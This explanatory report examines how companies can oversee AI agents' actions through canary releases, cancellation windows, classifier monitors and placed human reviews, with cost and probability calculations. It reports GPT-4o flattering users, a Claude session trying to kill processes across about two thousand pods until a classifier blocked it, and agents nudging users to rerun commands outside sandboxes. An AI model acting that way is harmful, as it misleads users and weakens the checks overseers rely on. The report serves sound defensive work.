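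Wang and colleagues' strongest practical evidence was that, in April, none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Anthropic has since changed its default. Their argument about unstated preferences still holds, but it supports sign-off only where people use it to apply those preferences, which most people in Anthropic's study didn't do.

Anthropic still recommends that people check Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It explained in an earlier post that someone who carefully reviews every action would lose some safety by switching to automated review. The evidence therefore supports automated review for the many routine actions that people would otherwise approve with little scrutiny, and careful human review for the few with serious consequences.

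The email to Peter Lang would probably pass a classifier like Anthropic's, because the user asked the agent to email customers and nothing in the message looks dangerous. The evidence of a problem is in the customer records, which the classifier wouldn't see because the agent read them through its tools. A manager shown the right evidence could still catch the problem.

The company can test how well its managers check merges by adding a few deliberately wrong ones to the queue and having the gate block those whatever the managers decide. If the managers approve most of the wrong ones, their sign-off on real merges gives little protection.

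## Gradual release and cancellation windows

A manager can check the facts in an email before approving it, but can't know how customers will react. Some may take a message about merged accounts for a scam, and a thousand replies in one morning could overwhelm the support staff. The company can release a small share of the actions and see the real effects before releasing more. It can also give each action a cancellation window, a delay during which someone can still stop it.

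### How a canary release works

Software companies often release new versions gradually. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its workbook on running large services, explains the method. A company gives the new version to a small group of users or machines, called the canary, and keeps the old version everywhere else as a control. It compares the two groups for a set time, then either widens the release or rolls it back.

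In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it receives but handles 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. An increase that small can look like ordinary variation, so the monitoring software has to count each version's errors separately. Comparing the service before and after the release is less reliable because people may use it differently on weekdays and weekends.

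Google recommends releasing to a small group first, called a canary, and watching for obvious problems, such as crashes, before moving to a larger group. The canary also has to last at least as long as one job. If an agent takes six hours to finish a job, a one-hour canary ends before anyone sees a result.

There is little public data on how well gradual release works. The navigation app company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*.

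Cloudflare had two global outages in late 2025. It says that in both, a faulty change reached its entire network in seconds. The company now releases most configuration changes in stages and automatically reverses them if monitoring detects a problem. One of its systems updates free customers first. Cloudflare expects that the fault behind the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

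### Releasing agents and their work gradually

Coding agents make gradual release more important because they start so many changes. In June, the hosting company Vercel said that agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier (paddo, *The Rollback Is the Product*, 2026). Many of these were only previews, but separate data from 22,000 developers showed a 31.3% rise in code changes merged without review. When a change hasn't been reviewed, a canary may be the last chance to catch a mistake before it reaches every user.

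Companies also use canaries for changes that people have reviewed. *Herschel* (2026) describes agents that write and test ways to make AI models run faster. Experts examine the results, and the approved changes go through a canary before wider release.

The agent itself can also be released gradually. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a new conversational assistant whose developers first ran it on replayed requests while the old system continued to answer users. They then gave it a little live traffic, ready to return to the old system immediately if anything went wrong, and expanded by region and language. For a change to a model's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends an automatic rollback if the agent's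 pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal, for example if a support agent suddenly issues ten times its usual number of refunds.

Some agents propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes freezing each change, testing it on fresh data and running a canary release before making it permanent. If the agent uses the test results to improve the change, the new version must be tested on new data. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation, but has not tested the method on a real agent.

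The same rule applies to the customer emails. If the first batch reveals a fault and the agent rewrites the rest, the company should start again with another small batch, because the rewrite may have introduced a new one. A company can return canary users to the old version of a program, but it cannot unsend the first batch of emails.

### How large the first batch should be

Suppose a fraction p of the emails is wrong, the company picks n of them at random, and every recipient of a wrong email reports it. The chance that one email is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are fine is (1 − p)^n. The batch therefore reveals at least one fault with probability

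1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the emails are wrong, a batch of 20 reveals a fault 64% of the time, and a batch of 60 reveals one 95% of the time.

In practice, many people ignore an email that makes no sense to them. If only a share c of those affected report the problem in time, the probability falls to

1 − (1 − pc)^n

The table shows the result when 5% of the emails are wrong.

| Share of affected customers who report it | Batch of 20 | Batch of 60 | Batch needed for 95% |
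|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 40% | 78% | 119 |
| 20% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 598 |

A batch of roughly 3/(pc) emails gives a 95% chance of at least one complaint, where p is the error rate and c is the share of affected people who report a fault. Halving c therefore doubles the batch needed. If one affected customer in five would complain, a batch of 60 with no complaints is still compatible with an error rate of about 24%, or some 470 wrong emails among the remaining 1,940.

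The company can learn much more from a small batch by contacting the recipients. If it phones all 60 and asks whether the email was correct, it may learn as much as it would by sending 300 emails and waiting for complaints.

The first batch also has to be random. If the company starts with its newest accounts, it may miss a fault that affects only customers who signed up before it changed its address form. The company should also compare complaints from the first batch with those from customers who haven't received an email yet, since every day some people contact support for other reasons.

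Even a random batch is likely to miss rare mistakes. If the agent has made two wrong merges in 2,000, the first 60 emails have only about a 6% chance of including either one. To have a 95% chance, the company would need to send about 1,550 emails, too many for the release to still be gradual. The first batch would probably not include the Langs' email, but a rule that looks for two active subscriptions would find their accounts far more easily.

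### When the people affected don't complain

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its ChatGPT chatbot. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed a small-scale test with real users.

The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April, noticed a problem by the 27th, and began a full rollback on the 28th. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy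 in GPT‑4o*.

A larger test with the same measures would probably not have helped. People rarely complain about flattery, so c was close to zero. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Before a gradual release, a company needs to decide which harms to look for and how to notice them.

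### Actions that become final after a delay

Unlike a commit gate, a cancellation window usually lets an action become final unless someone stops it, so a window that nobody watches only delays the action.

| Mechanism | During the delay | If nobody does anything | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed sending | The email waits with the sender's mail service | The service sends it | 5 to 30 seconds in Gmail |
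| Soft deletion | The record is hidden but still stored | The system destroys it | 15 to 60 days |
| Card hold, manual capture | The bank reserves the money | The hold expires and the customer keeps the money | 5 to 7 days online |
| Card hold, automatic capture | The bank reserves the money | The payment provider takes it | Set by the seller, within the life of the hold |

Gmail's "undo send" delays each email before sending it and can't recall it afterward. The delay is five seconds by default (Levine, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, 2023) and 30 seconds at most. Thirty seconds may be enough to notice a missing attachment, but an agent could send hundreds of emails in that time. A company can instead run its own queue with a delay of hours or days.

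Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it from ordinary users, while authorised staff can still restore it. Google's *Data Integrity* recommends it as the main defence against developers' mistakes. New code can bypass it, though, so Google advises building it into the storage service. A company should do the same for its agent, so that the only delete command the agent can use keeps the record.

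A card payment can be split into authorisation, which reserves the money, and capture, which takes it. Stripe, a large payment provider, lets a seller capture the money manually or, in a feature it is still testing, automatically after a set delay, according to its *Place a hold on a payment method*. Manual capture is a commit gate with a deadline, because the hold lapses if nobody approves the capture. Some card networks allow longer holds, up to 30 days, according to Stripe's *Place an extended hold on an online card payment*.

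These windows also differ in who can discover a mistake. A customer can notice a missing account or a pending charge and contact the company. But nobody outside the company can see an email that hasn't been sent, so only the company can catch mistakes during the delay. It has to send some of the emails to learn how customers react.

### How long the window has to be

Let F(t) be the share of mistakes that someone discovers within time t. If the window lasts w and it takes time r to cancel the action after someone discovers the mistake, the company can stop a share

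F(w − r)

of the mistakes. The rest surface too late or never. F also determines how well a gradual release works, because the share c in the batch calculation is F at the time when the company decides whether to continue. If it waits only two days between batches, a complaint that arrives on day three doesn't count.

Google found that people report or detect most account hijackings and data problems within 60 days, so it sees little reason to keep soft-deleted data longer. But in a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved gradual damage that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live.

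Suppose customers discover 20% of wrong merges within a week, 45% within 30 days and 75% within 60 days, and cancelling takes almost no time. Doubling a 30-day window would raise the share of mistakes the company could correct from 45% to 75%. Keeping the 30-day window and adding a daily automatic check could do slightly better. If the check found 60% of all wrong merges on the first day, and customers found the others at the same rate as before, the company could correct 78%.

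Google runs such checks on Gmail every day, so when a bug damages stored data, Gmail's developers expect to find it within 24 hours. The checks use a significant part of Gmail's computing power, and they can find only the kinds of damage that developers anticipated.

### Releasing the merges, refunds and emails

When the company merges two accounts, it should soft-delete the duplicate and keep a copy of the other account as it was before the merge. The younger Peter Lang may not notice the mistake until his subscription lapses a month later. A 30-day window could close just before he calls, while a 60-day window would leave the company about four weeks to restore his account. But a longer window requires the company to keep personal data longer, which may conflict with its duty to delete it.

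The company can't rely on the payment provider's window for cancelling refunds. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes this window as very short for card refunds, and after it closes the company has to charge the customer again. Customers typically see the money 5 to 10 business days after the refund, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, so the window will usually close before a customer could report a mistake.

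The company can hold the refunds in its own queue for three days and check them against the merges during that time, but customers with genuine double charges will wait longer for their money. The company should also check whether Stripe is set to email customers about refunds automatically. If it is, releasing a refund also sends a message that nobody at the company has reviewed.

A seller that often charges people twice could use card holds to avoid many refunds. If it waits a day before capturing each payment, it can cancel a duplicate at no cost. After capture, it has to refund the customer and doesn't get Stripe's processing fee back.

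For the emails, the company could shuffle the customers and release the messages in stages:

```
send 60 emails
phone the recipients, wait two working days
if anyone reports a wrong email: stop and find the cause

send 300 more
wait two working days, read all replies
if anyone reports a wrong email: stop and find the cause

send the rest
```

If 5% of the emails are wrong and one in five affected customers complains, the first two batches together have a 97% chance of revealing the problem, even without the phone calls. By then about 18 customers will have received a wrong email, compared with about 100 if the company had sent everything at once. The merges and refunds for later batches should wait too, because a fault in the emails may come from a fault in the merges.

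### What these methods can't contain

The first batch affects real people, and the company has to compensate those it harms where it can. It also has to decide who goes first. Cloudflare releases to free customers first, which protects its paying customers but leaves the free ones with more of the risk. A company could ask for volunteers, though they may not be typical of its customers.

Some harms appear too slowly or are spread too thinly to be noticed within any practical cancellation window. If the merged accounts make old receipts slightly harder to find, each customer may lose a few minutes a year and nobody will complain. If the emails gradually teach customers to trust messages that ask them to check their accounts, the harm may appear only when a scammer imitates those emails.

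Releasing to a smaller share of users doesn't always reduce the damage in proportion. Google's calculation covers failed requests and explicitly leaves out incidents such as data leaks. An email containing the password to the customer database can expose every customer, even if only one person receives it. A faulty canary can also harm the control group if both use the same database.

A partial release can cause problems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, warns that a change that is safe once complete may be unsafe while under way. For instance, if the company has merged half of the accounts, its website and support staff must handle both old and merged accounts until the release ends.

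Other acts, such as signing a contract or making a public announcement, can't be tried on a small scale first. The company can still delay them, but a delay before signing doesn't show how the other side will behave afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and more independent review before acts that nobody can repair.

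## Where to place reviews, and what they cost in speed and capability

The company's agent will produce 2,000 merges, 140 refunds and about 2,000 emails. Reviewers took about 33 seconds per decision with the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested. At that speed, a manager would need 38 hours to check every action, and would probably stop paying attention long before finishing. The company therefore has to choose which actions to review, and when.

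### When a review is worth its cost

A review point pays for itself when

p × d × L > R + W + S

Here p is the chance the pending commit is bad, d is the chance the review catches a bad one, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. R is the cost of the reviewer's time, W is the cost of the delay, and S is the average cost of good work that the review wrongly stops.

L includes only what the company saves by finding the mistake before the commit instead of afterwards. If staff can undo a wrong merge in five minutes, L is small. L rises sharply once an action can no longer be undone, so reviews usually belong just before that point.

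The company can estimate p from its records of past mistakes. If it has no such records, figures for human teams give a rough idea. In *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Of these, 1.6% caused an incident, as did 3.8% of the changes that firms classed as major.

The table below uses made-up losses: $100 for a wrong merge, $40 for a wrong refund, $500 for an email that reveals another customer's data, and $10 per customer for a fault in the text that all 2,000 customers receive. The manager's time costs one cent a second. In a long queue of routine requests, the manager spends 16 seconds on each and catches 14% of the mistakes, about the same share as the testers in Anthropic's study. On a short list with the evidence shown, the manager spends 33 seconds on each and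 catches 75%, roughly the share Hossain and colleagues' reviewers caught.

| What the manager reviews | p | d | L | Benefit (p × d × L) | Cost of the manager's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each merge | 0.1% | 14% | $100 | $0.01 | $0.16 |
| Each refund | 2% | 14% | $40 | $0.11 | $0.16 |
| Each email | 0.1% | 14% | $500 | $0.07 | $0.16 |
| Each of 20 suspicious pairs, merge and email together | 10% | 75% | $600 | $45 | $0.33 |
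| The text that all the emails share, once | 2% | 75% | $20,000 | $300 | $6 |

Reviewing every merge, refund or email separately costs more than it saves, even if the delay does no harm. Suppose a simple program picks out 20 suspicious pairs, those with two active subscriptions and different cards, and both wrong merges are among them. The probability that a reviewed merge is wrong, p, then rises from 0.1% to 10%, and reviewing each pair is worth more than a hundred times the cost of the manager's time. If the program catches only one of the two wrong merges, the benefit is still about $22 per pair.

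Under the rule, with these values, reviewing a refund separately is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $57. The company could let the agent make smaller refunds from a budget and send larger ones to a manager. But many refunds can be wrong for the same reason, such as when the agent mistakes every annual renewal for a double charge. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that costs $2,000 in total, and a ten-minute review of the whole list would catch it 75% of the time, that review would save $75 on average and cost $6.

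Wrongly refusing a request can cost more than the reviewer's time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw only a short description refused about 8% of legitimate requests. If each wrong refusal causes $5 of extra work, this adds about 41 cents to the average cost of a refund review.

The rule uses averages, so it suits losses that a company can absorb many times over but is a poor guide to actions that could ruin it. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier stopped the attempt. When so much is at stake, a review is worthwhile even if mistakes are very rare.

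### How weaknesses multiply

A review can stop a bad effect only if the effect passes through the gate and has a label that sends it to review. The reviewer then has to catch it. The share of bad effects that the whole arrangement stops is therefore

share stopped = share through the gate × share labelled correctly × share caught

Suppose 98% of bad effects reach the gate and 90% of those have the right label. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the arrangement stops 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.136, or about 12%, of all bad effects. At the classifier's 89% catch rate, it stops about 78%.

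In the same calculation, perfect coverage and perfect labels would raise the share that people stop from 12% to only 13.6%, so the company should first improve what its reviewers see or use automated review. With the classifier, perfect labels alone would raise the share from 78% to 87%.

Multiplying the shares assumes that the three weaknesses are independent, but a strange script could be hard both to label and to judge. If the failures overlap as much as possible, people stop 13.6% of bad effects and the classifier stops 89%. If they never overlap, the shares fall to 1.6% and 77%.

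Both catch rates also come from a single test with clearly dangerous coding commands, so they don't measure how often a person or a classifier would catch a wrong refund. The classifier could miss nearly all mistakes like the email to the elder Peter Lang.

### How long the agent waits

Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes of work to finish a task and stops ten times for sign-off. If a manager takes 15 minutes to answer each time, the task takes three hours. Batching the sign-offs into two reduces that to one hour.

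| Arrangement | Agent works | Agent waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate sign-offs | 30 minutes | 150 minutes | 3 hours |
| Two batched sign-offs | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| One sign-off at the end | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |

A faster agent doesn't help much if people remain slow to answer. Doubling the agent's speed would cut the time for a task with ten sign-offs from 180 minutes to 165. Automated checks add almost no delay. Hossain and colleagues' monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds per check, so ten checks would take about a quarter of a second.

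The agent can also continue with other customers while it waits, or the company can run several agents at once. This moves the delay to the reviewer. If 20 agents each make ten requests every 30 minutes, and each request takes 33 seconds to review, they create 110 minutes of review work in that time. The company would need four reviewers to keep the queue from growing.

Something similar seems to be happening in software teams. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, using 2026 data from 22,000 developers, associates AI use with a 441% increase in the median time code changes spend in review, while merged changes per developer rose by only 16%. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. Daily activity on unfinished branches had risen by 40% since the first quarter, compared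 with 17% on the main branch, where finished work goes. Faros and CircleCI, the company behind the second analysis, both sell tools to software teams, so they have an interest in describing a bottleneck. But both sets of figures suggest that agents have made it easier to start work than to finish it.

### Why one large batch isn't always better

Batching reviews reduces waiting, but it gives the reviewer more to check at once and lets an early mistake spoil more of the later work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models these tradeoffs.

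They first watched eight people check agents' work. Most people followed the same pattern. They looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the later steps. The model calculates the expected time from a verified step i to the end of the task if the next check comes after step j:

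T(i, j) = check + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [find + correct + redo + T*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m between i and j at which the first error could occur. T*(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, over all choices of later checks. The model finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step. In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90% of the time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule has checks after the second and third steps but none between the last two.

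Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. People averaged 229 seconds per task with intermediate checks and 265 seconds with one check at the end. Each check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. This is good evidence that large batches take longer to review, but it doesn't show how many more mistakes people miss in them.

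The benefit depended heavily on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so the checks would save less time with a more reliable agent. The model includes only time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

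A simpler calculation shows how the number of reviews should grow with the length of a task. Suppose the agent works for H minutes, makes one serious mistake with probability q, and has to redo everything between the mistake and the next review. If n evenly spaced reviews each take a minutes and catch any mistake, they add an expected

n × a + q × H / (2n)

minutes. This is smallest when n = √(qH / 2a). For eight hours of work, a 50% chance of a mistake and 15-minute reviews, the best number is about three. For 32 hours of work with the same chance of a mistake, it is about six. A task four times as long needs only twice as many reviews, provided the agent can redo the work safely. Irreversible actions need their own review before they happen, wherever they fall in this schedule.

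For the account merge, two sign-offs are probably enough. At the first, the manager could check the first 20 merges on the staged copy, along with the rule the agent used to match accounts. If the rule has an obvious fault, the agent has to redo 20 merges instead of 2,000. At the second, when all the work is ready but nothing has left the company, the manager looks at the suspicious pairs, the refund list and the shared email text.

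### What software teams learned about approval

Software companies had the same argument about human programmers. Many required a manager or a change advisory board (a committee from outside the team) to approve every change to a live system. DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud, has compared how teams with different approval processes perform.

The programme's founders reported in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that teams needing outside approval took longer to deliver changes, delivered them less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. The book, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

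Not every kind of approval was linked to worse performance. According to *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book, teams that required approval only for high-risk changes did neither significantly better nor significantly worse, and teams whose members reviewed one another's changes did better.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises a second round of research, from 2019, which again found no evidence that formal outside review reduces failures. DORA suggests that such review may even increase failures, because slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them together, and a large release does more damage if it goes wrong. DORA recommends review by colleagues, automatic tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It also warns that companies often respond to a failure by adding more approval, which leads to larger releases and makes the problem worse.

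The FCA's later review supports much of this. Approval boards at the financial firms accepted more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none in 2019. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems. But firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year also had fewer incidents, so a well-established process may help.

All these findings are correlations. Companies with fragile systems may require more approvals because they expect trouble, and a board that rejects nothing may still make programmers prepare more carefully. Most software changes can be rolled back, unlike a sent email. The findings are a good reason not to send every agent action to a distant committee, but they don't show that a manager's review of the Langs' email would be useless.

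AI makes small batches more important. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, found that greater AI use was associated with faster delivery, but also with more failed releases and unplanned repair work. It identifies small batches and strong version control as two of seven practices that increase the benefits of AI. It also warns that its results come from comparing people and don't prove cause.

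The report also describes Adidas, where teams that could test and release their work independently gained 20% to 30% in productivity from AI, while teams that had to wait for slow feedback from a shared business system gained little or nothing. If agents work much faster than programmers, slow review will probably limit their productivity even more.

### What agents gain and lose

Anthropic reports that among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, users of Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on automated review, deliver about 25% more pull requests. If fewer interruptions explained the whole difference, manual approval would reduce a team's output by a fifth.

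The true slowdown from reviews could be much smaller, because this is an association, not a trial result. Teams that choose auto mode may already use agents more, or have better tests that make them comfortable with less supervision. Pull request counts also don't measure whether the work was useful.

Automated review uses a small amount of extra model output for every tool call, and it sometimes blocks good work. At the payroll company Gusto, the auto mode classifier has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, but it doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes.

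Whether an agent completes fewer tasks depends on the kind of structure. These are results from the earlier experiments, with and without each one:

| Structure | Type of task | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged files (YoloFS) | Routine file operations | 98% | 99% |
| One check before the whole task commits (Cordon) | Customer service | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Rollback with a note about the failure (AgentRewind) | Engineering | 62% | 88% |
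| Undo between repair attempts | Cloud failures | 23% | 69% |
| Monitor that blocks violations and unclear cases, with Llama 3.1 8B | Office tasks | 87% | 83% |
| Placeholder replies for held actions (KAIROS) | Open-ended tasks with planted instructions | 55.5% | 37.1% |
| Refusal of actions that have no good undo (POLAR), with gpt-oss-120B | Retail requests | 46% | 21% |

The experiments used different models and tasks, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. But agents did as well or better when they could act, see real results and undo their mistakes, and worse when the software blocked an action or withheld a reply they needed.

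It can therefore be true both that structure makes agents less capable and that safe undo makes them more capable. Undo helps because the agent can try something risky without making the next attempt harder, and nobody has to approve each return to a snapshot. But one small model did worse when it continued from snapshots than when it started over.

The software itself adds very little delay. *Atomix* adds microseconds to each tool call, and staging files with YoloFS causes almost no slowdown. Cordon added about five seconds to the average risky task, but the researchers approved every request automatically. If a real manager had to approve the requests, the wait would probably be far longer than the rest of the task.

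A restriction that blocks the wrong actions can also leave the company less protected. In 41 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, a sandbox was part of the problem. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds or access to graphics processors, but still let agents delete files inside the project. When a command fails, many coding agents offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and after enough offers, users turn the sandbox off. If the share of bad effects that pass through the gate then drops from 98% to 75%, the share that people stop in the earlier calculation falls from 12% to 9%.

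Most of this evidence comes from tests. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, found only one study of agent applications in real use, apart from studies of agents that operate cloud systems. A company should therefore measure its own waiting times, wrong refusals and missed mistakes before it relies on these figures.

### Tasks that lose the most

Reviews hurt an agent's performance most when it has to respond quickly to something it can't copy or pause. Suppose an agent negotiates a delivery price with a supplier by chat. If a manager takes 15 minutes to approve each of the agent's 12 messages, the approvals alone take three hours, and the supplier may sell to someone else. The agent can't continue with a placeholder for the supplier's answer, and it can't take back an offer that has revealed how much the company is willing to pay.

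The company can instead approve limits before the negotiation begins, such as a maximum price, a latest delivery date and a list of facts the agent must not reveal. The agent can then talk freely within those limits, and a manager signs off on the final contract. This also makes the agent somewhat less capable, because it may have to turn down an unusual offer that the manager would have accepted.

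Review delays are also a problem in incident response, the work of restoring a failed service. If an outage costs a shop $1,000 a minute, a 15-minute wait for sign-off costs $15,000. Suppose 4% of repairs would make things worse and a reviewer would catch three quarters of those. The review is then worth the wait only if a bad repair would cost more than $500,000.

The financial firms in the FCA's review shortened or rushed some of their usual checks for emergency changes. Of more than 33,000 such changes, 1.5% caused a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. This doesn't prove that the checks were unnecessary. The FCA points out that an incident was often already open, so staff may not have recorded a new one, and people may also take more care in an emergency.

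A company could give an agent that repairs services advance approval to restart them or restore an earlier software version, since the agent can usually reverse these actions. The company should still require sign-off before the agent deletes data, even during an outage, because losing customer records could easily do more harm than another 15 minutes offline.
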